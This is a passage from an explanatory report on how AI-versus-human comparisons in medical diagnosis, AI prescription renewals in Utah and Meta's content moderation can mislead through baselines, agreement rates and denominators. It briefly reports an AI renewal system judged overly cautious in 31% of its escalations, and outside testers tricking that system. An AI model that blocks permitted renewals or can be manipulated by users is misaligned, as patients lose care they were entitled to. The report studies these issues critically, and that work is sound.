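If the physicians on the emergency cases also had references, the move from journal cases to emergency cases narrowed the gap by another 14 points, with the physicians gaining 11 points and the AI losing three. If they worked without references, the comparison should start from the second row, and the change of cases narrowed the gap by 28 points. Either way, the choice of cases mattered at least as much as the choice of tools. The emergency result is more useful for most hospitals, and it is consistent with a Harvard study of emergency-room patients.

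A writer can choose among several accurate ratios from the same results. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) opened by reporting that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, which fits the comparison with physicians who had references. The subheading of 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, gave a ratio of 3.7 for rare diseases and emergencies. That ratio comes from the journal cases and the physicians without references. On the emergency cases, the ratio was 1.7.

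Access to references did not close the gap in another medical test either. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, Google's conversational medical AI, on multiple-choice questions about medicines. Pharmacists checked the questions, which came from American and British drug formularies, the official guides to what each drug does and how to prescribe it. Both AMIE and primary care physicians did better when they could look up drug information, but AMIE still outperformed the physicians on the harder questions. Careful doctors look up unfamiliar drugs, so this is stronger evidence for the AI than a closed-book win would be. But the test was still multiple choice and did not involve real patients, who may forget to mention another drug they take.

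### Whose work the AI would take over

Neither version of Microsoft's test included specialist teams, although the journal's cases often needed several specialists to solve. Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare such systems with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. The answer depends on who would otherwise treat the patient. In a remote clinic with one family doctor and no specialist within a day's travel, the right comparison is with a generalist who has reference materials, and MAI-DxO's results are encouraging. A large teaching hospital can learn little from the same results about whether the system would improve on the care its patients already get.

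The appropriate human baseline also depends on whether people already use AI. The physicians in the 2025 test could not consult language models, but many doctors now use them at work. A hospital where they do is choosing between its current combination of doctors and AI and a different combination, so a score for doctors working without AI doesn't measure either option.

A mismatch of specialties can be harder to notice than a ban on textbooks. Ferber and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2026, compared an autonomous AI agent with ten physicians on 311 emergency department cases. The agent diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly and the physicians 78.1%. The physicians came from internal medicine, radiology and haemato-oncology, which deals with cancers of the blood. A radiologist spends most of the day reading images and seldom questions a new patient about stomach pain. Emergency physicians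 might have narrowed the 9.7-point gap. But the agent ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024, and a current model would probably score higher.

Time and incentives also matter outside medicine. Content moderators might make 8 mistakes per 100 posts when they have 30 seconds for each post, and 5 when they have a minute. An AI system that makes 6 would make fewer mistakes than the hurried moderators but more than the unhurried ones. If the platform allows 30 seconds, the first comparison reflects its current workflow, and the AI would reduce errors. The second comparison shows that the platform could reduce them further by giving its moderators more time. A company that publishes only the first comparison leaves out this alternative. Its managers may have good financial reasons for rejecting it, but they should disclose those reasons.

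Paying people by the case, or asking them to finish as many cases as they can, as Microsoft did, has a similar effect to a short time limit because it encourages them to move on. Nobody knows how much better Microsoft's physicians would have done with an hour for each case and a bonus for every correct answer. Microsoft could easily have left the instruction out, though it is unlikely to account for most of a 65-point gap, since the physicians had no time limit and could have gone more slowly.

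Wei and colleagues turned the recommendations from their review of human baselines into a checklist covering baseline design, recruitment, testing, analysis and documentation. Researchers should state which population their participants represent, recruit enough of them to support the comparison, and give people and AI the same test items. They should prevent differences in instructions, interface or effort from deciding the result. They should also report the uncertainty in the human score and describe the participants and procedure in enough detail for others to judge the baseline.

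Microsoft's 2025 test does fairly well by these criteria. Nori and colleagues describe their physicians, give both sides the same interface, randomise the order of the cases and state the restrictions. The test is weaker on effort and population, because generalists working alone and from memory do not represent the people who normally solve such cases. Readers can identify these weaknesses only because the test is well documented. Many claims that an AI system outperforms people include no description of those people.

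Referees can demand a description of which humans were tested, and under what conditions, before a paper is published, but companies that announce results on their own websites don't go through this review. In 2026 a referee for *Nature* reviewed a study of AIDOC, an AI agent that questions patients, diagnoses them and plans treatment inside a simulated records system. The referee wrote that the evidence did not yet support the claim that AIDOC outperformed physicians, and called the evaluation opaque and potentially biased.

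### Comparing AI with an ideal expert

Critics of AI can make the opposite mistake by comparing it with an ideal doctor whom few patients ever meet, a rested specialist in the right field who has the full history and time to think. *DxDirector*, a paper on a language model that directs the whole process of diagnosis, cites research that puts the misdiagnosis rate in clinical practice at close to 20%. A critic who expects near-perfect diagnosis from an AI system is therefore asking for more than medicine now provides. MAI-DxO also got 20% of its emergency cases wrong, but this does not show that it matches doctors, because the case mixes differ and nobody has standardised them.

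Microsoft's test offers an extreme example of an unfair human standard. The correct answer to each case was the journal's published diagnosis, which physicians at a real hospital had reached with the help of specialists and laboratories. MAI-DxO scores 83%, compared with 100% for those physicians. But they score 100% only because the answer key is their own conclusion, and the journal was unlikely to publish a teaching article about a case they hadn't solved. They also had the patient in front of them and far more than 12 minutes.

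박 reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams handle such difficult cases in real hospitals. This is a fair description of well-equipped hospitals, and it rules out any claim that MAI-DxO has outperformed the best medical care. The objection is weaker where patients wait months for a specialist or never see one. Nori and colleagues make this point about remote and under-resourced settings, though they tested no one who worked under those conditions with real patients.

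Averages hide how much individuals differ. The best physician in the 2025 test got 41% of cases right, twice the group's average. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, still did better, getting 49.3% without Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors. So the AI's advantage under those conditions did not depend on a few weak participants. When the AI's lead is smaller, whether deployment makes sense can depend on the spread of human scores.

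For example, suppose specialists at a hospital misread 4% of scans but see only a fifth of them. Generalists read the rest, mostly at night, and misread 14%. If difficult scans are equally common in both groups, the hospital's overall error rate is 12%:

*0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 14% = 12%*

An AI system that misreads 8% makes twice as many errors as the specialists, and a critic could truthfully say so. Replacing everyone with it would still reduce the hospital's errors by a third. A vendor could truthfully say that too, and would be leaving out a better option. If the specialists keep their scans and the AI takes only those that generalists now read, the error rate falls to 7.2%:

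*0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 8% = 7.2%*

A hospital can find that option only if the study reports results for specialists and generalists separately. The option won't be visible in a single average for "physicians" or in a comparison with the best specialist on the staff.

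## Agreement with clinicians counted as accuracy

Some studies measure how often an AI system reaches the same conclusion as a clinician who saw the same patient, without separately checking which conclusion was correct. Readers then mistake the agreement rate for accuracy. Because the clinician is both the human comparator and the reference standard, the AI system loses as much credit for correcting a clinician's mistake as for making its own.

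Agreement with clinicians sets limits on an AI system's accuracy, but they can be wide. Suppose clinicians diagnose 90% of patients correctly and the AI agrees with them on 81%. If the clinicians were right about all of the other 19%, the AI's accuracy is 71%. If the AI was right every time the clinicians were wrong, its accuracy is 91%. The AI could therefore be much worse than the clinicians or slightly better. Researchers who don't know how often the clinicians are right cannot work out even this range.

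An AI system can also do well while often disagreeing with clinicians. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier evaluation of 461 virtual urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai, a medical centre in Los Angeles, where an AI system's recommendations matched the clinicians' in 56.8% of cases. Experts who reviewed both rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of cases and the clinicians' in 67.1%. Treating the agreement rate as accuracy would have understated how well the AI performed.

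### The Doctronic study

Doctronic, an American company, runs a website where patients describe their symptoms to an AI and can then pay for a video visit with a doctor. Hayat and colleagues, who all own equity in the company, tested its AI on 500 consecutive urgent-care visits from the first week of March 2025. In each visit, the AI questioned the patient by text and wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a second note. The first diagnoses on the two notes matched in 405 visits (81%), and the treatment plans were compatible in 496 (99.2%).

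The clinicians, however, had received the AI's note before they met the patient. They could ignore it, but it could still influence their answers, which the researchers used to grade the AI. This is incorporation bias, in which the result under test influences the reference standard, and it breaks the FDA's rule that the two must be independent.

The study doesn't show how large the effect was. If clinicians working without the note would have matched the AI in 70% of visits, adopting its diagnosis in only 37% of the remaining visits would produce the reported 81% agreement. Agreement rises equally whether the note reminds a clinician of something important or leads them away from a correct diagnosis.

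The four pairs of sample notes in the paper suggest that clinicians relied on the AI's work. All four clinicians wrote "See intake" in place of some of the patient's history. One, treating oral thrush, prescribed an antifungal rinse in the AI's exact wording, except that the duration was 14 days instead of "7-14 days". Another, treating a sore throat, wrote little more under "Plan" than that they had gone over the intake's plan with the patient, so comparing that entry with the AI's plan is close to comparing the plan with itself.

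Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that the notes may have anchored the clinicians, and they recommend testing clinicians who have not seen the notes. They also point out that clinicians could learn things from the patient that the AI had not, which would have lowered agreement. They had a fair reason to measure agreement, since the right diagnosis is sometimes ambiguous and they had no follow-up to settle it. They say their findings show "agreement, not accuracy", but elsewhere in the paper they conclude that Doctronic can produce "an accurate diagnosis and a safe treatment plan in virtually all cases".

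### A language model as judge

The 99.2% figure comes from another AI system, OpenAI's GPT-4. Hayat and colleagues gave it each pair of notes, with written instructions for deciding whether the two were consistent. This kind of judge costs little to use, and researchers can rerun it on the same notes. They can also publish its instructions, as Hayat and colleagues did, so that anyone can see what counted as a match.

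The instructions were lenient. Two treatment plans counted as consistent if one included a test that the other skipped, if one contained everything in the other and more, or if one was a single phrase and the other a long list with a similar approach. The instructions gave "leg swelling" and "deep vein thrombosis" as an example of matching diagnoses, although leg swelling is a symptom with many harmless causes and deep vein thrombosis is a blood clot that can kill. The AI's sample notes list several tests and several treatments to use if a test comes back positive, so they had a good chance of including everything in a clinician's short plan.

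Two of the sample pairs also raise doubts about how well the judge applied its instructions. In one, a man with long-standing acid reflux had trouble swallowing. The AI and the clinician both recommended an endoscopy and continued treatment with an acid-suppressing drug, but the judge rated their plans inconsistent and gave the notes a similarity score of 3 out of 10. In the sore-throat case, the AI's first diagnosis was a viral infection, and it recommended an antibiotic only if a test confirmed strep. The clinician learned that the patient's daughter had just had strep and decided to treat the patient for strep too. The judge rated those plans consistent and scored the notes 8 out of 10. These two ratings look like mistakes in opposite directions, but four sample pairs are too few to show how often the judge erred.

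The average similarity score across all 500 visits was 6.1, on a judge's scale where 4 to 6 meant moderate differences and 7 to 9 meant close clinical alignment. The score covers the overall impression of the patient as well as the plan, so it doesn't contradict the 99.2%, but it suggests that many pairs counted as compatible without being very similar.

The researchers could have made the 99.2% easier to interpret by also pairing AI notes with clinicians' notes about different patients who had similar complaints. If the judge had passed 90% of those mismatched plans too, the 99.2% would mostly reflect how similar urgent-care advice is from one patient to the next. The 81% for diagnoses is less open to this doubt, because the most common diagnosis, acute sinusitis, made up only 5% of visits.

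### Re-examining only the disagreements

A physician then read the pairs in which the judge had found that the first diagnoses differed. The first diagnoses matched in 405 of 500 visits, which leaves 95 disagreements, but the paper reports 97 and does not explain the other two.

| Physician's finding | Visits | Share of the 97 | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's note better | 35 | 36.1% | 7.0% |
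| Clinician's note better | 9 | 9.3% | 1.8% |
| Same diagnosis in different words | 36 | 37.1% | 7.2% |
| Not possible to say | 17 | 17.5% | 3.4% |

The paper's abstract reports the 36.1% and the 9.3% and describes the diagnoses as equivalent in the remaining cases, although the physician could not decide on 17 of them. Of all 500 visits, the AI's note was better in 7.0% and the clinician's in 1.8%. The study does not show which was better in the other nine in ten visits.

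The split of 35 to 9 is too lopsided to be chance, and it is the study's best evidence in the AI's favour. But it comes from one physician, who could easily recognise the AI's notes. The physician was also comparing the AI's full note with a clinician's note that often referred back to it for the history. The physician preferred an AI note listing kidney stones, a kidney infection and the tests to tell them apart over a clinician's note that gave "flank pain" as the diagnosis and advised ibuprofen and watchful waiting. The AI's reasoning may well have been better there, but it was certainly better documented, and it is hard to separate the two from the notes alone.

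Re-examining only the disagreements is called discrepant analysis. It biases an agreement rate upwards because it can turn disagreements into matches but cannot turn matches into disagreements. Counting the 36 differently worded diagnoses as matches would raise the study's rate from 81% to about 88%. Had the physician also reviewed the other 405 visits, they might have found false matches, such as "leg swelling" paired with a clot, which would have lowered the rate. In its guidance, the FDA tells companies not to report results updated in this way. To their credit, Hayat and colleagues did not revise their 81%.

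They did draw a conclusion about safety from the disagreements, reporting that the AI's notes never introduced a potentially harmful error in any of them. Here incorporation bias and discrepant analysis make each other worse. If a clinician copied a dangerous mistake from the AI's note, the two notes agreed, so the physician checking for such mistakes never reviewed the visit.

### From urgent care to prescription renewals

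Doctronic next used the study to support a different task, renewing prescriptions. In October 2025 Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules for companies with new AI products, signed a one-year agreement letting Doctronic's AI do this. The state announced the programme the following January. The AI checks the patient's identity and prescription and asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. It then either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

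Doctronic's proposal, part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites the study as evidence of its model's "accuracy". It gives the 81%, the 99.2% and the 36.1% of disagreements in which the AI did better, but not the 9.3% in which the clinician did better. That omission is strange because the number would have helped Doctronic. A reader who sees only the 36.1% might suppose that clinicians did better in the rest. The proposal also omits that the clinicians had read the AI's notes, which matters much more. Doctronic did attach the full study, so the state had the limitations on file.

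The study's influence on the approval is less clear. Deseret News (2026), citing Politico, reported that Doctronic had shared the 99.2% figure with regulators, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) wrote that the data had "impressed" Utah's Department of Commerce. The study does not appear in the department's press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The state also says that several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch and that it adopted many of their changes. The study probably helped persuade the state to consider Doctronic's proposal. But if the state had taken the study as proof of safety, it would have had little reason to make physicians check every early renewal. Doctronic's own proposal also describes the pilot as a way to validate the AI on refills.

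Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the state should have demanded data on refills before launch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. The study contains almost none. By the diagnoses on the AI's notes, nine of the 500 visits were for ordinary high blood pressure and five for an underactive thyroid. Influenza alone accounted for more than that. Urgent care usually involves working out what is wrong with the patient today, while a renewal requires checking whether a drug that suited the patient some months ago still does, which may depend on a kidney test or blood pressure reading taken since then. Even perfect agreement on sinusitis and influenza would therefore reveal little about whether the AI would detect that a patient's kidneys can no longer handle a blood pressure pill.

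The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) drew a similar distinction in a May 2026 memo, writing that urgent-care prescribing and the renewal of long-term medicines carry different risks, and that a patient's past records matter most for renewals. Doctronic's AI relies on the patient's answers and on Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions that contains no laboratory results. The office also argued, reasonably, that many human renewals use no more information than this. Covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with limited review, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. The office concluded that nobody could yet characterise the safety of AI renewals with confidence, partly because patients choose whether to use the service.

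### The pilot's first five months

The agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a 10% sample, which would be a much lighter check than the state agreed to. In every phase, one of the main measures is how often the physician agrees with the AI.

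In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. A second physician looked at those cases and usually thought the request was unnecessary. Agreement rose to 97% when a renewal was counted as appropriate if either physician approved it.

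This is another example of discrepant analysis. The second physician saw only the refusals, so the second review could only raise the 91% rate or leave it unchanged.

For example, out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 for renewal. The first physicians would approve 655 of these and query 65. The second physicians would see only those 65 and approve 43, leaving 22 queried. If the second physicians were exactly as strict as the first, they would also query 65 of the 720 if they read them all. Since they queried only 22 of the cases they saw, the other 43 they would have queried must be among the 655 approvals they didn't see.

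| | Second physician approves | Second physician queries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician approves | 612 | 43 | 655 |
| First physician queries | 43 | 22 | 65 |
| Total | 655 | 65 | 720 |

On this assumption, at least one physician approves 97% of the AI's recommendations, but both approve only 85%. Each physician alone approves 91%, so the second reading does not make the AI look safer than the first did. The state could find the real numbers for the top row by giving second physicians a random sample of approvals along with the refusals, without telling them which were which.

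The remaining 15% would not all be bad renewals. In this example, two physicians agree with each other in 88% of cases, so much of what looks like AI error may be ordinary disagreement between doctors. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation to the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with one another. This is encouraging evidence about how well the AI judges the facts it has, but much weaker evidence about whether those facts are complete, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer and the AI didn't ask, the AI and the physicians could all agree to renew a blood thinner.

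In the other 28% of cases, the AI passed the request to a physician. Physicians judged 69% of the clinical escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The 91% would then no longer apply, because the AI would be recommending renewals that it now passes to a physician. The state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

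All these percentages also rest on few patients. The pilot was still in its first phase, which covers only 250 people under the agreement. If each had made one request, the 97% would mean that neither physician was satisfied with about five of 180 recommended renewals.

### Objections and the state's reply

Doctors' groups objected from the start. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk, and that medicine involves "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as reaching an answer. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the pilot only once it was running. They also argued that every refill requires a fresh review of doses,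 side effects and interactions, and that without one, patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Medical Board (2026) ratified the letter unanimously at its May meeting, where its chair, Alan Smith, warned that the AI depends on what patients choose to report.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a licensed physician was approving every renewal in phase one, that each later phase would begin only after the AI had proved consistently safe, and that officials could change or cancel the pilot at any time. Officials also invited the board to help review the data, including the rate of agreement between the AI and physicians.

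This answers the complaint about immediate danger fairly well, since a physician checks the AI's decisions before they reach the pharmacy, but it does not settle what evidence would justify removing that physician. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote in June that agreement rates alone do not establish that the AI is safe to use independently. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses clinically significant problems or wrongly approves or denies refills. It also warned of automation bias, clinicians' tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. If Doctronic's reviewers have that tendency, the 91% is inflated for the same reason as the 81% in the earlier study.

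Some of the most useful criticism concerned particular drugs. After members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns, the AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list of about 190 drugs that the AI could renew. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed questions about bleeding before every refill and a physician visit at around 90 days. An average agreement rate across all the drugs would hardly have revealed these problems, because a few risky renewals barely change it.

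About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents, though physicians had authorised every renewal in that time. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its AI and the physicians above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

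Commentators have repeatedly complained about the lack of outside scrutiny. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarised a commentary that found little evidence from before the launch and no plans for an independent evaluation after it. Bressman's *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) described an emerging pattern in which companies set their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and study performance only after deployment. The state has since begun an independent review. Its value will depend on whether the reviewers see a random sample of approvals as well as the disputed cases, and whether they question patients directly instead of relying on the AI's notes.

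In July 2026, the 500-visit study was still the only publication about Doctronic's technology. The company planned peer-reviewed studies for later in the year and expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The state had asked the medical board to help it assess about 40 new pilot proposals. By October, three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, had pilots in Utah, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

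## How the choice of denominator changes an error rate

An error rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of chances to make them, and whoever publishes the rate chooses which chances to count. In the Doctronic study, the 35 visits in which the physician preferred the AI's note were 36.1% of the disagreements but 7.0% of all visits. The gap can be much wider in content moderation, because software scans every post and nearly all posts are harmless.

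Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts, of which 15,000 break the rules. A moderation system removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. It has therefore caught 9,000 violations and left 6,000 up.

| Rate | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals per post | 1,000 of 1,000,000 | 0.1% | How often does publishing a post end in a wrongful removal? |
| Wrongful removals per removal | 1,000 of 10,000 | 10% | When the system removes a post, how likely is it to be wrong? |
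| Missed violations | 6,000 of 15,000 | 40% | How much rule-breaking content stays up? |
| All mistakes per post | 7,000 of 1,000,000 | 0.7% | How often is the system wrong about a post in either direction? |

The second rate is 100% minus precision, and the third is 100% minus recall. The first makes the system look best, and a system that removed nothing would score 0% on it. It also depends heavily on how many harmless posts people publish. If users added another million holiday photos and the system left them all up, the rate would halve to 0.05%, but the people whose posts were wrongly removed would be no better off.

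The share of checked posts that are wrongly removed is especially misleading when a company compares software with people. Suppose moderators check 5,000 posts that users have reported and remove 2,500 of them, including 100 by mistake. They wrongly remove 2% of the posts they check, compared with 0.1% for the software, so the company could truthfully say that its AI makes this mistake one-twentieth as often. But 4% of the moderators' removals are wrong, compared with 10% of the software's. The software's rate per post is low mostly because its workload includes many harmless posts, few of which a moderator would have considered removing.

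### Meta's two rates for wrongful removals

Meta has published its error rate both per post and per removal. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), released in March, summarised new data on "global enforcement precision" by saying that people had produced hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, and that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of them. That is a rate per post, whereas precision is a rate per removal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision for the same quarter at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta therefore wrongly removed fewer than 1 in 1,000 posts, but about 1 in 10 of its removals were mistakes.

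Meta gave both rates side by side in December, which was good practice, but the highlights of the March report kept only the smaller one. Particle's *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, a news aggregator's summary, gives counts of over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. That is more than 570,000 a day in total, but if "hundreds of billions" means 200 billion, it is only about 0.03% of all content.

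Meta estimates precision by having people label each item in a sample of removed content as violating or not, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties. The measurement covers most, but not all, of Meta's enforcement actions. The rates are easy to confuse. Meta itself writes that at 98% to 99% precision, 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items would be "incorrectly identified", when it means correctly.

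Neither rate includes violations that Meta left up, so the company can reduce its counted mistakes by removing fewer posts. If the system in the example removed half as many posts with the same precision, it would make 500 wrongful removals instead of 1,000. It would also miss 10,500 violations, or 70% of them, instead of 6,000.

A similar effect may explain part of Meta's improvement in 2025, after it narrowed its enforcement to allow more speech. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that wrongful takedowns fell by half while total removals fell by as much as 50%. Meta acknowledged the trade-off in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, writing that enforcement can be too narrow and miss violations or too broad and make too many mistakes. It also said the amount of violating content had stayed about the same in most areas, which is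 some evidence that misses did not rise much.

The size of a reported fall in mistakes also depends on the starting quarter. *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, by Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, shows that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Successful appeals more than doubled, although total appeals stayed level. A fall in mistakes measured from that quarter therefore starts from an unusually high point, at least for nudity.

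### Removals before any user report

Platforms also publish a proactive rate, the share of their removals made before any user reported the content. In its March report, Meta said it removed over 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. TikTok removed 204.5 million videos in the third quarter of 2025, 99.3% of them proactively, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*.

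The denominator of the proactive rate is removals, so a scam advert that stays up does not affect it. If the system in the example made 9,200 of its 10,000 removals before any report, its proactive rate would be 92%. The rate would still be 92% if the system had missed 60,000 violations instead of 6,000, and a platform that ignored every user report would have a rate of 100%.

The proactive rate is a useful measure of how much a platform relies on its users to find the content it removes, but it cannot show how well the platform protects them. Davy mentions leaked documents in which Meta estimated that 10% of its advertising revenue came from scammers. Meta said the leak gave a selective view, but the estimate at least addresses how much fraudulent advertising got through, which no proactive rate can do.

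### The case for relying less on outside reviewers

On the day it published its March report, Meta also announced the results it was using to justify a larger role for AI. Besides the figures on sexual solicitation, it said that one system was stopping 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which a review team had caught, and that AI had cut user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%.

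| Claim | Missing denominator | Missing test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| More than twice as much solicitation caught | All the solicitation there was to catch | Whether both sides checked the same posts; which reviewers took part and how long they had |
| Rate of mistakes down over 60% | Posts checked or posts removed, and the starting rate | Who decided what was a mistake; whether misses counted |
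| 5,000 new scam attempts stopped a day | All scam attempts, and all the system's alerts | Whether any team was looking for them; how many scams people caught and the AI missed |
| User reports of impersonation down 80% | All impersonating accounts | The period; whether reporting became harder or easier |

The denominator missing from the second claim could greatly change the number of wrongful removals. Suppose moderators check 5,000 posts and remove 1,000, of which 900 are solicitation and 100 are harmless. An AI system that catches twice as much correctly removes 1,800. If the 60% refers to mistakes per removal, the rate falls from 10% to 4%, and the AI makes 75 wrongful removals. If it refers to mistakes per post checked, the rate falls from 2% to 0.8%, and an AI that scans a million posts makes 8,000 wrongful removals. Readers should not have to guess which was meant, but Meta's test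 was probably much closer to the first case, because a company is unlikely to boast about a system whose removals are mostly wrong.

The scam claim has a different flaw: it counts only scams that people missed. People score zero on those by definition, so any system that catches one does better. A fair comparison would also count the scams that people caught and the AI missed. Stopping 5,000 real scams a day is still valuable, but it is a better argument for adding the AI to the review teams than for replacing them.

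Meta also does not specify which people the AI outperformed, referring only to "people" and an "existing review team". MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* says the comparison was with outside moderation companies. Bloomberg reported that Meta would cut back the work of these companies, which include Accenture. If the AI was compared with hurried contractors, giving them more time or better training might have produced some of the same improvement.

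Meta's stated safeguards are more reassuring than its figures. It compares each AI system with its most experienced reviewers before deployment, requires the system to meet accuracy benchmarks, and keeps monitoring accuracy afterwards. People still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts and on reports to the police, and users can report posts and appeal removals.

These are sensible rules, but Meta does not say what the benchmarks are. The comparison with experienced reviewers is also easy to misread, because their decisions seem to serve as the reference standard, while the system only has to beat "current methods", a mix of older software and ordinary reviewers. A system could therefore pass while making more mistakes than the experienced reviewers do.

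The rollout has also sped up. In March, Meta (2026) said it would deploy the new systems "over the next few years". MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported that by June, Meta planned to send many more human review requests to language models before the end of the year. A faster schedule leaves less time for the careful phases Meta promised, though it might also mean the tests went well.

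### How platforms estimate what they missed

Appeals and checks on removals cover only content that a platform acted on. To find violations it missed, the platform has to check content it left alone, usually through prevalence sampling. It takes a random sample of content views, reviewers label the content in each one, and the share they label as violating is the estimated prevalence. Sampling by views gives more weight to a violation that a million people saw than to one that nobody saw.

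Such samples must be very large because violations are rare. If 0.1% of views are of violating content, a sample of 10,000 views will contain about 10 violations, but chance could easily make the count 5 or 16. Meta put the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.10% to 0.11% in late 2025. If that range is a 95% confidence interval, a simple random sample would need about 1.6 million labelled views to produce it. A platform can label fewer views if it samples suspicious content more heavily and then corrects for the oversampling.

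A larger sample does not correct mistakes by the people who label it. Their effect on the estimate is:

*measured prevalence = true prevalence × share of violations labelled correctly + share of harmless content × share of it labelled wrongly*

Suppose that 0.1% of views are of violating content, and that reviewers recognise 65% of it and never mislabel anything harmless. Measured prevalence will be 0.065%. If training then teaches them to recognise all of it, measured prevalence will rise to 0.1%, although nothing on the platform has changed. Measured prevalence would rise by the same amount if reviewers still recognised only 65% of violating content but started mislabelling 35 in every 100,000 harmless items.

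Changes in labelling can have a large effect on measured prevalence. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked, which affected how they labelled the samples. It had given largely the same explanation a quarter earlier for increases in several categories on Facebook and Instagram.

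That effect matters for the first results since the March announcement, published in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of the year. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10%–0.11% to 0.07%–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. This is better evidence than any of the March claims because it reflects what users saw, including violations that both people and AI missed. But the fall is about as large as the increase that new labelling practices produced on Instagram. Meta also said in March that AI would start helping to measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. If similar models now remove violations and label the samples, a violation that both miss will appear in neither the removals nor the prevalence estimate.

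Violent and graphic content became more common over the same period, rising by about 0.05 percentage points on each platform. Meta attributes this increase to real-world events, while it credits the improvement to its AI. Both explanations may be right, but Meta provides no comparison that could test either one.

Precision also improved, to around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. On Instagram, wrongful removals fell from as many as 13 in every 100 removals to about 8. The figures are consistent with Meta's claim that AI makes fewer mistakes than people, but they cannot confirm it because they combine decisions made by both.

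### Why precision falls when violations are rare

Precision also depends strongly on prevalence. If half of a million posts break the rules, a system with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity correctly flags 475,000 posts and wrongly flags 25,000, for a precision of 95%. If only 1,000 break the rules, the same system correctly flags 950 but wrongly flags 49,950 of the other 999,000, and its precision falls to about 2%.

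| Share of posts that break the rules | Precision at 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% |

A vendor that tests its system on equal numbers of harmless and violating posts can report 95% on every measure. But if only 0.1% of a platform's posts are violating and the system removes posts by itself, about 98% of its removals will be wrong. For 90% of removals to be correct, with the same sensitivity, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 9,500 harmless posts.

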